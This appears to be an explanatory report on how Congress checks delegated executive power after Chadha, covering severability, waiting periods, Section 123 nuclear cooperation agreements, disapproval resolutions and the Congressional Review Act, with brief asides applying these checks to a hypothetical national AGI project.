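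No court had ever ruled on section 5(c). In July, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who supported Meeks, said that the White House was treating the law as unconstitutional when no judge had found it so (DeCamp 2026, *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House*).

Demand Progress' *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo from a group that campaigned to enforce the resolution, sets out the legal case for Meeks. Its argument is that in *Chadha* Congress was taking back one use of a power it had delegated, while section 5(c) delegates nothing. On this view, the president never had the power to fight Iran without authorisation, so Congress was enforcing a limit already in the Constitution. Fisher had made a similar argument about delegation decades earlier.

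This difference from *Chadha* is real but may not be enough. If the president had no authority to fight, he was already obliged to stop, and the resolution added nothing to that duty. If he had some authority, for example to protect troops under attack, a vote that took it away changed his legal position. Burger's test applies to such a vote whether or not Congress delegated a power first, and the presentment clause he relied on makes an exception only for adjournment. A court could still limit *Chadha* to delegated powers, but Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, which strongly opposes the war, says the present Supreme Court is unlikely to do so soon.

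### How a non-binding vote can matter in court

The resolution may have weakened the president's legal case for the war even if it did not bind him. Scott Anderson, a Brookings Institution fellow and former State Department lawyer, made this argument in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), shortly before the Senate vote.

Executive branch lawyers claim that the president can use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and the fighting is too limited to count as a "war" in the constitutional sense. They rely heavily on history. Presidents have often used force without approval, and the lawyers argue that Congress has acquiesced. They take the idea from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. Frankfurter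 wrote that a long, unbroken executive practice that Congress knew about and never questioned could inform the meaning of the president's powers. Congress plainly questions such a practice when it adopts a resolution ordering the president to stop.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the same case supports a similar argument. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Anderson argues that because Jackson included implied will, Congress can put the president in this weakest position without passing a statute. Executive branch lawyers have cited simple and concurrent resolutions as evidence that Congress accepted a use of force, so they would find it hard to argue that such resolutions count only when they favour the president.

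A vote may also make judges more willing to hear a case. Courts usually avoid disputes over war powers, but some have suggested that they could decide one if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". The phrase comes from Justice Powell's opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a case about the president's power to end a treaty. Powell thought the case was premature partly because the Senate had not passed a resolution objecting to the president's action.

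Anderson even suggests that a concurrent resolution might serve this purpose better than a vetoed joint resolution, since the concurrent resolution is a finished act of Congress and the vetoed one has failed.

His argument about acquiescence seems sound, but the effect of one vote is probably modest. The executive's claim rests on many episodes over two centuries, and a court would have to weigh a 50 to 48 vote against them. Later votes also made Congress's will less clear. The Senate rejected a further House-passed resolution on Iran by 50 votes to 49 on 24 September and another by 51 to 48 on 19 November. Government lawyers could cite these votes as signs that Congress had changed its mind. Even under Jackson's test, a judge would still have to decide how much power the Constitution gives the president over a war that Congress opposes.

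### What followed the vote

President Trump did not withdraw. According to Just Security, he declared the ceasefire over, reinstated a naval blockade of Iran and resumed bombing. His administration appeared to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities, which would restart the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting.

On 23 July Meeks introduced a House resolution that would require the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to sue to enforce the June vote, which was meant to help with standing. At a briefing for congressional staff in May, summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Anderson said that individual legislators almost certainly could not sue, though Congress as an institution might be able to. The speakers thought members of the armed forces had the strongest claim. Anderson added that a concurrent resolution could authorise a lawsuit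 on Congress's behalf, which would give the vote a practical use whether or not its order to withdraw was binding.

NIAC Action, a private group that represents Iranian Americans, was the first to go to court. It sued the administration in Washington on 24 September, according to Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, and asked a judge to declare that the war violated the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress the power to declare war. A judge could rule on that claim without deciding whether section 5(c) is valid. The administration was still pursuing the war in late November. Anderson (2026) noted then, in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, that the Democrats would control both chambers in the new Congress but lack the votes to override a veto.

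### When informal vetoes work

The president ignored both chambers, but NASA obeyed the informal veto of two committees because the agency and the committees expected to deal with each other again. Suppose that exceeding a ceiling without permission would save NASA $20 million this year, but that the committees could retaliate by taking away its flexibility, which would cost it $10 million in each of the next five years. NASA does better by asking unless it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 40 per cent.

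Trump would need Congress again too. At the time of the June vote, Reuters reported that his administration was expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars for the war. An essay in Lawfare argues that needing Congress, along with the risk of lawsuits, gave him a reason not to openly flout the War Powers Resolution. But he evidently cared more about the war than NASA did about any one overrun, and a Senate that had passed the resolution by only two votes could not convincingly threaten to retaliate. Repeated dealings with Congress restrain an official only if Congress is willing to retaliate and the official would rather give way than accept the penalty.

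Irreversible decisions are even harder to control through the threat of budget cuts. The head of a national AGI project might promise, as Beggs did, to get the approval of four committees before any deployment. If the head broke the promise, the committees could cut the project's budget the following year, but they might not be able to undo what the model had done in the meantime. The threat might also fail to deter a head who was about to leave office or who considered the deployment worth any later budget cuts. Members who thought the country was racing a rival to AGI would be reluctant to cut the budget at all.

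The committees would have more leverage earlier in the project. If each larger training run needed new money, the head would have to come back to them for each one, and would probably keep a promise to ask before the next. The committees would have much less leverage over a final step that cost almost nothing, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy.

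## What happens to a delegated power when its veto clause is struck down

Severability is the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court holds one clause unconstitutional. The question is hard for a legislative veto because Congress might not have delegated the power without the veto.

If a court struck down the veto clause in the harbour statute, it would leave in place a law that Congress did not pass, whether or not it also struck down the leasing power. Suppose the House passed the statute by 240 to 190, with the clause letting either chamber cancel a lease, and 60 of the 240 would have voted no without that clause. If the court removes only the clause, the president keeps a power that 250 of the 430 voting members would have refused him. If it also removes the leasing power, he can lease nothing, although a majority voted to let him lease harbours under supervision.

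### The two answers in Chadha

Before the U.S. Supreme Court could rule on the veto in *Chadha*, it had to decide whether the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations would survive without the veto. Congress's lawyers argued that it would not. They said the government would therefore have to deport Chadha even if he won, so he had no standing to sue.

Chief Justice Burger relied mainly on section 406 of the immigration act, a severability clause providing that if any particular provision was invalid, the remainder "shall not be affected". He took this to create a presumption that the suspension power survived, and he did not think the history rebutted it. Congress had found private bills intolerable. In 1937 Representative Martin Dies complained that the House had spent five and a half hours on four of them without disposing of any. In 1948 Congress began requiring both chambers to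 approve each suspension, and within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that this was unworkable for thousands of cases annually. Burger saw too little evidence that Congress would have returned to private bills had it known it could not keep a veto. He also thought the statute was workable without one, since the Attorney General would still report each suspension and Congress could still pass a law against it.

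Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice White, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Congress had insisted on a two-house veto in 1940, approval by both chambers in 1948 and a one-house veto in 1952, and had consistently refused to give the executive complete discretion. Rehnquist also cited older cases about statutes with invalid exceptions. If a court deletes only the exception from a grant of power, the power becomes wider than the legislature enacted. In his view, a severability clause could not settle whether Congress would have accepted the wider power.

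Rehnquist seems to have the better reading of the history. No Congress had ever let the Attorney General suspend deportations without some check, and a severability clause covering the whole immigration act is weak evidence of what members thought about this veto. But nobody can know what Congress would have done if its only choices had been passing private bills or giving the Attorney General unchecked power. Burger's view prevailed largely because he put the burden of proof on those who opposed severing the veto.

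### The test in Alaska Airlines

The Court gave a fuller test in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 gave certain airline workers who lost their jobs a right to be hired first by other airlines. It also let either chamber of Congress veto the Labor Department's regulations for the programme. Some airlines argued that the unconstitutional veto clause made the whole programme invalid.

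The Court started from the usual rule that a court removes only the invalid clause if the rest can operate as a law, unless Congress evidently would not have enacted the rest alone. But almost any statute can operate without its legislative veto, so the Court also asked whether the statute would still work as Congress had intended, which depends on how much the veto mattered to the original bargain. The airline programme met this test easily. Congress had written the duty to hire into the act itself and left little to regulation, and members had given the veto little attention.

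A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result earlier that year in *City of New Haven v. United States*. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programmes he disliked. The act let the president defer approved spending unless either chamber objected. When President Reagan deferred housing and community development money in 1986, New Haven and others sued. The court held that without the veto, the president's power to defer spending for policy reasons was also invalid. It reasoned that Congress had meant to stop presidents from withholding money and would not have granted that power unchecked.

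In the Arizona land withdrawal litigation, by contrast, the delegated power survived the loss of its veto clause. In January 2012 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar closed about a million acres of federal land near the Grand Canyon to new mining claims for twenty years. Under a 1976 act, Congress could veto any withdrawal of 5,000 acres or more by concurrent resolution. Mining interests argued that without this veto the Secretary could not make large withdrawals. A district judge rejected the argument in *Yount v. Salazar* (2013), and an appeals court agreed in 2017. The act had a severability clause, and it still required the Secretary to send Congress a detailed report on each large withdrawal and limited each one to twenty years unless renewed.

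The two cases are more alike than their results suggest, because the 1976 land act was also partly an attempt to rein in the executive. They differ in how much restraint remained without the veto. The land act still restrained the Secretary in several ways, while the deferral clause would have given presidents much of the freedom that Congress had meant to take from Nixon.

The airlines, the cities and the mining interests all challenged vetoes that Congress had not used against them, because they wanted to invalidate the power or programme attached to the veto. Chadha, by contrast, needed the power to remain valid.

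### Why courts usually keep the power

According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have generally severed vetoes since *Alaska Airlines*, although that decision did not make every veto severable. One reason is the principle, which the Supreme Court repeated in that case, that a court should not invalidate more of a statute than necessary. Another is the burden of proof. Legislators seldom leave a clear record of how they would have voted on a different bill, so whoever has to prove how they would have voted will usually lose. The consequences of striking down whole statutes probably matter too, because people had relied for decades on what officials did under laws that contained vetoes.

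The drawback of striking down only the veto clause is that the executive can end up with more power than any Congress voted to give. Opponents of the harbour statute wanted no leases, and some supporters wanted leases only with a veto, yet the president can now sign leases without either chamber's consent.

Congress can also correct a court more easily when it wrongly strikes down a power than when it wrongly preserves one. To take back a power that a court has preserved, Congress usually has to override a presidential veto, as the House had feared when Roosevelt asked for reorganisation authority. If the court strikes the power down, the president can ask for a new grant, which requires only ordinary majorities and his signature. After *New Haven*, the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and Congress rewrote the deferral clause without a legislative veto within the year.

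This seems a good reason for courts to strike down the power in doubtful cases, at least when the power mainly serves the executive. The reason is weaker when private individuals depend on the power. If Rehnquist's view had prevailed, Chadha and others in his position would have faced deportation while waiting for Congress to pass a new statute, which it might never have done.

### Emergency economic powers

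The president's control over foreign transactions in an emergency is probably the most important power to survive the loss of its original check. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act grants this power only when the president has declared an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended one against the president's wishes.

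After *Chadha*, Congress could no longer end a national emergency by concurrent resolution. In 1985 it substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding that veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress therefore knowingly left the president with the emergency powers and a weaker check on them. But it had little bargaining strength, because the president could also have vetoed a bill to take the powers away.

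Dozens of emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. In 2025 President Trump used the act to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners, and he raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

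Two of the opinions discuss Congress's loss of control, but neither traces it to *Chadha*. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that, on the government's reading, only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could restrain the president's tariff power. He cited the joint-resolution clause without mentioning the concurrent resolution it replaced. Justice Gorsuch's remark about the difficulty of retrieving a lost power also comes from this case, and it does not mention the legislative veto.

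Gorsuch saw that difficulty as a reason to require clear wording before concluding that Congress had delegated an extraordinary power. Under that approach, courts can partly make up for a lost veto by leaving the delegated power in place but reading it narrowly.

However, the remedy does not have the full support of all six justices in the majority. Only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that mentions the veto-proof majority, and Barrett would require less clarity from Congress than Gorsuch would. The other three thought the act's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

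Reading a statute narrowly does not limit powers that Congress granted clearly. Justice Kavanaugh noted in dissent that the challengers and the majority both accepted that the president could use the act to block some or all imports. He thought it odd that a president could stop every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on those imports. Congress has lost its concurrent-resolution check on import bans too.

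### Inseverability and fallback clauses

Congress can state in the statute whether a delegated power survives if its veto clause is struck down, so that courts don't have to guess. Under an inseverability clause, if a court strikes down one named provision, another becomes invalid too. A fallback clause sets out what applies instead. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators who still want to enact a veto consider stating whether it is severable, because an agency might otherwise end up with "unchecked authority".

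In 1991 the Court struck down the Washington airports authority's review board, which was made up of members of Congress. The 1986 statute that created the authority provided that if a court order prevented the board from acting, the airports' directors would lose the power to take any action they had to submit to it. Without a new law, they could not have gone ahead with decisions such as the master plan for National Airport.

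This gave the directors a strong reason to want Congress to fix the statute. It also helped their opponents. The Court allowed the residents' group to sue partly because a ruling against the board would stop the master plan. An inseverability clause tends to discourage people who benefit from a power from challenging the veto, and to encourage people who dislike the power to do so.

After the replacement board also failed in court, Congress abolished it in 1996. The directors were then free of the board's review, much as they would have been if the Court had severed it. But Congress freed them by passing a law, and it could have set other terms.

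Federal courts would probably honour a clause that says what happens if part of a statute is struck down, though it is not settled that they must. *Bowsher v. Synar* provides good evidence. Congress had foreseen that the courts might reject the Comptroller General's role in cutting the budget, and provided that the cuts would then take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. One side asked the Court to save the Comptroller General's role by striking down Congress's power to remove him instead. The Court refused because the fallback clause already specified what should happen. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Kavanaugh wrote for three justices that courts should follow both severability and inseverability clauses, at least absent extraordinary circumstances.

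Rehnquist's dissent in *Chadha* suggests a possible objection. If a severability clause creates only a presumption about what Congress wanted, an inseverability clause may also create only a presumption. West Virginia's highest court took this view in 2005, when it struck down one part of a medical malpractice law and kept the rest despite an inseverability clause.

An inseverability clause is usually better evidence of what legislators wanted than a severability clause, which is often boilerplate covering an entire act. A clause that ties a specific power to a specific veto shows that its drafters had considered what should happen to the power if the veto were struck down.

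In practice, inseverability clauses usually depend on a court ruling. A president can call the veto void, ignore a vote under it and keep using the delegated power until someone with standing wins a lawsuit. That delay may be tolerable for a twenty-year ban on mining claims, but an inseverability clause in a statute on AGI would achieve little if the training run at issue ended before the court ruled.

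## Waiting periods before an executive decision takes effect

Under a report-and-wait requirement, an official must notify Congress of a planned action and wait a set period before taking it. If the harbour statute had one, the president would send Congress each proposed lease and could sign it sixty days later. In the meantime, Congress could pass a law blocking the lease, or members could press for better terms.

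Chief Justice Burger defended waiting periods in a footnote in *Chadha*. Without the one-house veto, he wrote, the deportation statute resembled a report-and-wait clause the Court had accepted in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941). That clause required the Attorney General to report new rules of procedure for the federal courts to Congress at the start of a session, and the rules took effect only after the session closed. Congress could not cancel them by resolution, but it had time to legislate. In 1973, Congress used a similar opportunity to delay proposed rules of evidence by law, and then rewrote them.

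These clauses remain valid after *Chadha* because the delay comes from the original statute, which has already met bicameralism and presentment. Congress does not have to vote again to impose the delay, so no later vote changes anyone's legal rights. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1982 appeals court opinion that found no apparent constitutional problem for much the same reason. But as Justice White complained, Congress must still pass a law to stop the decision.

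### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act contains one of the more elaborate waiting periods. It applies to the agreements that must be in place before the United States supplies another country with reactors, nuclear fuel or related technology. Under the statute, the Secretary of State negotiates each agreement with the technical help and consent of the Secretary of Energy, and both consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

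The agreement must contain nine terms. The other country promises not to use what it receives for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, to guard it properly, and not to pass it on without American consent. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material and for where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A country without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the United States. If the country tests a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand its material back. The safeguards remain in force after the agreement ends, and the conditions also apply to plants built with sensitive American technology.

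The State Department then assesses whether the agreement meets each criterion and whether the safeguards are adequate in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which has a classified annex. The president sends the text and the assessment to the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs Committees and consults them for at least thirty days. He must also find in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.

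A second period of sixty days follows for any agreement that covers a sizeable reactor. Both committees must hold hearings and recommend approval or disapproval. If the agreement contains all nine terms, it can take effect at the end of the period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. The president may exempt an agreement from a term that he thinks would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger national security, but the exempted agreement cannot take effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval.

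Congress wrote most of this arrangement in July 1985. Until then, Section 123 had let the two chambers block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which *Chadha* had made unenforceable. Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, as it did for national emergencies that year. But here it also got something in return. It added the thirty days of consultation, the compulsory hearings, the comparison with each criterion and the approval requirement for exempted agreements. That requirement matters most, because it makes a president who wants to depart from the standard terms find majorities in both chambers. (Lawyers disagree about how far Congress can impose approval requirements in general.)

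In December 1985, during the waiting period for an agreement with China, Congress passed a joint resolution that let the agreement take effect but barred exports under it until the president had made certain certifications and another thirty days of session had passed. No president made the certifications until 1998. Congress thus delayed trade under the agreement for more than twelve years without defeating it, although the resolution needed President Reagan's signature.

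The consultation period has been less useful. In 2008 President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Russia and approved it in the same letter, with the sixty-day period to begin as soon as the thirty-day consultation ended. The Congressional Research Service said at the time that this perhaps defeated the purpose of consulting the committees, since he had already decided.

### Counting the days

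Section 123 measures both periods in days of continuous session. The definition, in *42 USC 2159*, counts every calendar day except those when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days. The final adjournment of a two-year Congress breaks the count, so an unfinished period must start over in the next Congress.

A day can count toward the waiting period even if the chamber does no work. A chamber that holds a pro forma session, lasting a few minutes, every three days has not adjourned for more than three days, so the count continues. Members can therefore be at home campaigning during the time they have to review an agreement.

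Other statutes use calendar days or count only days when a chamber sits. The U.S. Code's *Special rules relating to Congressional procedures* excludes long adjournments from the Trade Act's ninety-day period, along with any Saturday or Sunday when either chamber is not in session. Lawyers sometimes disagree about whether the day of submission counts, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress settle this in the statute.

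### The Saudi agreement on the calendar

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a thirty-year nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August, when Congress was in recess. As Parks (2026), in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*, reported, the ninety days of review would begin when members returned. Senators later expected to vote before 13 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. Counting back ninety days from that date gives Monday 14 September, which fits the end of the recess. On that assumption, the calendar looks like this:

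| Date in 2026 | Event | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The president submits the agreement during the recess | 0 |
| 14 September | Congress returns and the count starts | 0 |
| 14 October | The consultation period ends | 30 |
| 15 October | Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduce a joint resolution of disapproval | 31 |
| 29 November | The Senate committee's 45 days to report the resolution end | 76 |
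| 13 December | The sixty-day period ends | 90 |

The counting method affects which Congress reviews the agreement. Ninety calendar days from 24 August would have ended on 22 November, before the Senate could force a vote on the resolution. Under the Trade Act's method, the period would have lasted until about 15 January 2027, assuming that neither chamber sat at weekends or took another long recess. By then the new, Democratic-controlled Congress will have taken over. Even under Section 123's own method, if the period had started three weeks later, it would not have finished before the old Congress ended, and the count would have restarted in the new one.

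The agreement seems to be on the easier of the two tracks. Scholars at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy found that its text appears to include all the required terms. Critics object that it opens a possible route to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, depending on a two-year joint study, and does not require the kingdom to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The law allows both. In March 2026 Markey, Merkley and five other senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4243* (2026), which would have required a joint resolution of approval for any Saudi agreement, but it did not become law. The two-track system depends on the criteria that assign agreements to each track, and those criteria predate the Additional Protocol.

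Congress had tried to address that gap in a defence law for the 2020 fiscal year, which restricts the president from submitting the proliferation assessment for a country without an Additional Protocol. The administration sent Congress a report in November 2025. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, took this as a sign that the administration would go ahead without an Additional Protocol.

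A waiting period gives Congress time to examine a decision but cannot make its committees use that time. Congress gave the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement little scrutiny. The Arms Control Association's issue brief *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says that Congress held no public hearings, although Section 123 requires both committees to hold hearings. Two side letters and the classified part of the assessment remain secret. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, but the text does not mention this.

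As of early December, the Senate had not voted. Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers while Republicans controlled them, and that its sponsors wanted to put members on record. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Arab Gulf States Institute expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Merkley and Markey promised to keep trying to stop it, or to add restrictions, once their party took over.

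Even if both chambers had passed the resolution, it might have come too late. Section 123 blocks an agreement only if the resolution becomes law within the sixty days, which ended on 13 December. If Congress had passed the resolution and sent it to Trump on 4 December, his ten days to sign or veto it would have run until 16 December. He could have let the sixty days end, brought the agreement into force and then vetoed the resolution. Congress could still have tried to override the veto, but the agreement would already have been in effect.

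### Whether Congress can lengthen the wait

The Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017 requires the president to report to Congress before easing certain sanctions on Russia and then, ordinarily, to wait thirty days. If both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval in that time, he must keep waiting while he considers whether to sign it. If he vetoes it, he must wait longer to give Congress time to attempt an override.

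The extension raises a constitutional question that an ordinary waiting period does not. The president must wait longer because Congress has voted for a measure that he has not signed and may veto. Read literally, Burger's test forbids this, because the vote alters the duties of someone outside the legislative branch. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point, but lower courts have considered delays that Congress or its agents control.

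Two of these cases arose from the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. Under the act, a company that loses a bid for a government contract can protest to the Comptroller General, the congressional officer from *Bowsher*. The agency generally has to pause the contract while he considers the protest, originally for up to 90 working days. He could shorten the pause by deciding early or dismissing a frivolous protest, and at first he could also lengthen it. His recommendation does not bind the agency, but he reports to Congress if the agency rejects it.

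In *Ameron, Inc. v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1986), the government argued that the pause during a protest let the Comptroller General, an officer of Congress, control executive decisions. A federal appeals court upheld the pause. The court thought any intrusion on the executive was too slight to matter, because the Comptroller General could consider only how much time the protest needed, the agency could go ahead in urgent cases, and it could ignore his recommendation.

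Another appeals court agreed in *Lear Siegler, Inc. v. Lehman* (1988), but used a different test. It asked whether Congress was controlling how the executive carried out the law or merely affecting it, and weighed Congress's needs against the disruption to the executive. It thought that sorting acts into "legislative" and "executive" would only cause confusion. It also warned against taking Burger's phrase about altering legal rights and duties too literally. A congressional subpoena, for example, imposes a duty on a private citizen without needing the president's signature.

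By contrast, *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994) struck down the second review board for the Washington airports. The airports' directors could either accept the board's recommendation or send Congress their reasons for refusing. If they refused, they could not carry out their plan during the sixty days Congress had to respond. Congressional leaders supplied the lists from which the board's members were chosen, and eight of the nine were still members of Congress. The court concluded that the board remained Congress's agent and that its power to delay a decision was a use of federal power.

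The court distinguished the contract cases on two grounds. A losing bidder started the contract pause, whereas the airport board chose when to cause a delay. An agency could also override the contract pause in some circumstances, but the directors could never override the board.

The first ground seems the important one. If every delay needed an override, Section 123 would be unconstitutional, and nobody suggests that it is. An override probably matters only when Congress or its agent has some control over the delay. On this reading, the harbour statute could make every lease wait sixty days. It could probably add thirty days whenever a rival shipping line filed a protest, especially if the Navy could proceed in an emergency. It probably could not let the Armed Services Committees add thirty days to any lease they chose.

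The Russia act falls between these examples. Congress decides whether to trigger the extension, and the president cannot override that decision, so *Hechinger* counts against the act. But the board in *Hechinger* was a small group that could hold up a decision without anyone proposing a law. The Russia act requires both chambers to pass a joint resolution, and the extra time lasts only while that resolution goes through the steps the Constitution prescribes. The president can also end the first extension at any time by signing or vetoing the resolution.

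Section 123 provides another argument for the extension, because it already lets Congress lengthen a statutory wait without the president's consent, at least as a side effect of adjourning. If the two chambers agree to adjourn for a month, the count of days stops and the president has to wait a month longer. He can't veto the adjournment, because the Constitution exempts votes on adjournment from presentment.

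The Russia act's extension therefore seems more likely than not to survive a court challenge, though the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome hard to predict. Congress can avoid the doubt by setting a longer waiting period in advance. Sixty days would leave time for a veto and an attempted override if both chambers voted within the first month, but it would also delay decisions that nobody opposes.

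Congress can shorten the delay by providing fast procedures for approval as well as disapproval, as some statutes do. If a joint resolution of approval becomes law on day ten, the executive can act on day eleven. Section 123 uses a legally riskier method for agreements that do not involve a sizeable reactor. These agreements must wait thirty days after the president submits them in final form, but the two committees can waive some or all of that period by written resolution. Under *Chadha*, it is doubtful that committees can change the president's legal position in this way, even in his favour.

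### What the executive may do during the wait

A waiting period protects Congress's choice only if the decision can still be reversed until the period ends. The strictest clauses therefore forbid the action in the meantime. Section 123 bars cooperation until the process is complete, but a president can still announce the deal and host a signing ceremony. Both make rejection more embarrassing for the United States, which may make Congress hesitate.

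Other statutes let the action begin at once. Under a nonproliferation law in the U.S. Code (2008), the president can continue aid to a country that would otherwise lose it if he has reliable assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons and certifies that ending the aid would seriously harm vital American interests. His certification takes effect on the day Congress receives it. Congress then has thirty calendar days to enact a joint resolution against the aid. Because some of the money may already have been paid out by then, this procedure works better for a stream of payments than for a single delivery.

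Congress can also allow a temporary measure during the waiting period. When a president asks Congress to cancel spending it has approved, the Impoundment Control Act lets him withhold the money, in some circumstances, while Congress considers the request. This is harmless if the agency can still spend the money afterwards, but if its authority to spend expires during the wait, the money goes unspent even if Congress never approves the cancellation. For a national AGI project, a statute might let officials test a finished model on isolated computers during the wait but not connect it to outside systems. That would be a sensible compromise only if the isolation held and nobody could copy the model.

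Many waiting periods have an emergency waiver, which lets the executive act immediately if it declares that the situation is urgent. The override in the contracting act is a modest version, under which an official can let work continue despite a protest if "urgent and compelling circumstances" will not permit waiting for the decision. Some waiver is reasonable where delay could lead to deaths. But the official who wants to avoid the wait usually also decides whether there is an emergency, and courts are reluctant to overrule that judgement in foreign affairs. In 2019 the Trump administration used a waiver of this kind to bypass Congress's review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

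Under Section 123, a president who says that national security requires him to drop one of the nine terms must win a vote in both chambers, so he has reason to claim the exception only when he needs it. An emergency waiver instead lets him skip the waiting period, which gives him reason to claim an emergency whenever he expects Congress to object.

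## Joint resolutions of disapproval and the president's veto

A waiting period gives Congress time to pass a law against a decision. That law is usually a joint resolution of disapproval, which stops an executive action that would otherwise go ahead. Congress uses these resolutions for nuclear agreements, arms sales and agency regulations, among other things. They satisfy *Chadha*, but they give Congress no new legal power, since Congress can always legislate against a decision. A statute that provides for disapproval usually adds only a standard text, a deadline and a faster vote.

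The president can veto the resolution, and he probably will, because the action is normally his own or his officials'. Congress then needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, the numbers compare with the old legislative vetoes like this:

| Device | Votes that stop the action | Votes that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |
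| Two-house veto | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Joint resolution of disapproval, after a presidential veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

Under a one-house veto, the president needed the support of about half of each chamber to keep a decision in force. Now that he can veto a joint resolution of disapproval, he needs just over a third of one chamber. If his party holds only 45 Senate seats, his decision stands even if eleven of its senators vote against him.

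### When a disapproval can succeed

The Congressional Research Service describes four situations in which Congress may still find the device useful:

- A new president is in office, and the action was his predecessor's.
- The action comes from a body whose policy the president does not control.
- The president supports the action but lets the resolution become law for political reasons.
- Opposition in Congress is large enough to override a veto.

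The local government of Washington, D.C., is an example of a body outside the president's control. Its council must send most of its laws to Congress for review. In December 2025 it sent an act that, according to Bloomberg Tax's *District of Columbia* (2026), separated the city's tax rules from parts of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a federal tax law. The House voted 215 to 210 to disapprove the act, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The Senate agreed, and President Trump signed the resolution on 18 February 2026. The five-vote margin in the House was enough because the president supported the resolution.

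Examples of a president yielding to Congress are harder to find. Ronald Reagan came close in 1985, when he signed the resolution that delayed nuclear exports to China, but it let his agreement with China take effect.

### How the Congressional Review Act works

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is the best test of the joint resolution of disapproval, because it covers rules from across the federal government and has a thirty-year record. It requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. After submission, members have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval, and the Senate has 60 of its own session days to pass it on a fast track, which requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

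If Congress adjourns for the year before a rule has had its full 60 days, the period starts again in the next session. This matters most after an election. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) gives 16 August 2024 as the start of the last such period under President Biden. The Congress that took office in January 2025 could therefore use the fast track against rules from Biden's last five months and send its resolutions to Trump.

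A disapproved rule is void, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it. Courts have not settled how similar a new rule can be, though one federal appeals court recently read the phrase narrowly. If the president agrees, a disapproval needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but a later law to lift the ban on similar rules would ordinarily need 60 votes there. Congress cannot use the fast track to change a single clause, because the act prescribes the text of the resolution, which rejects the whole rule.

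### The record since 1996

Congress and the president had overturned 42 rules by 11 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. They overturned at least one more in 2026.

| Year | Actions overturned | Signed by | Origin of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton administration |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | 14 from the Obama administration, 1 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017 |
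| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2013 |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | First Trump administration |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden administration |
| 2026 | At least 1 | Trump | Biden administration |

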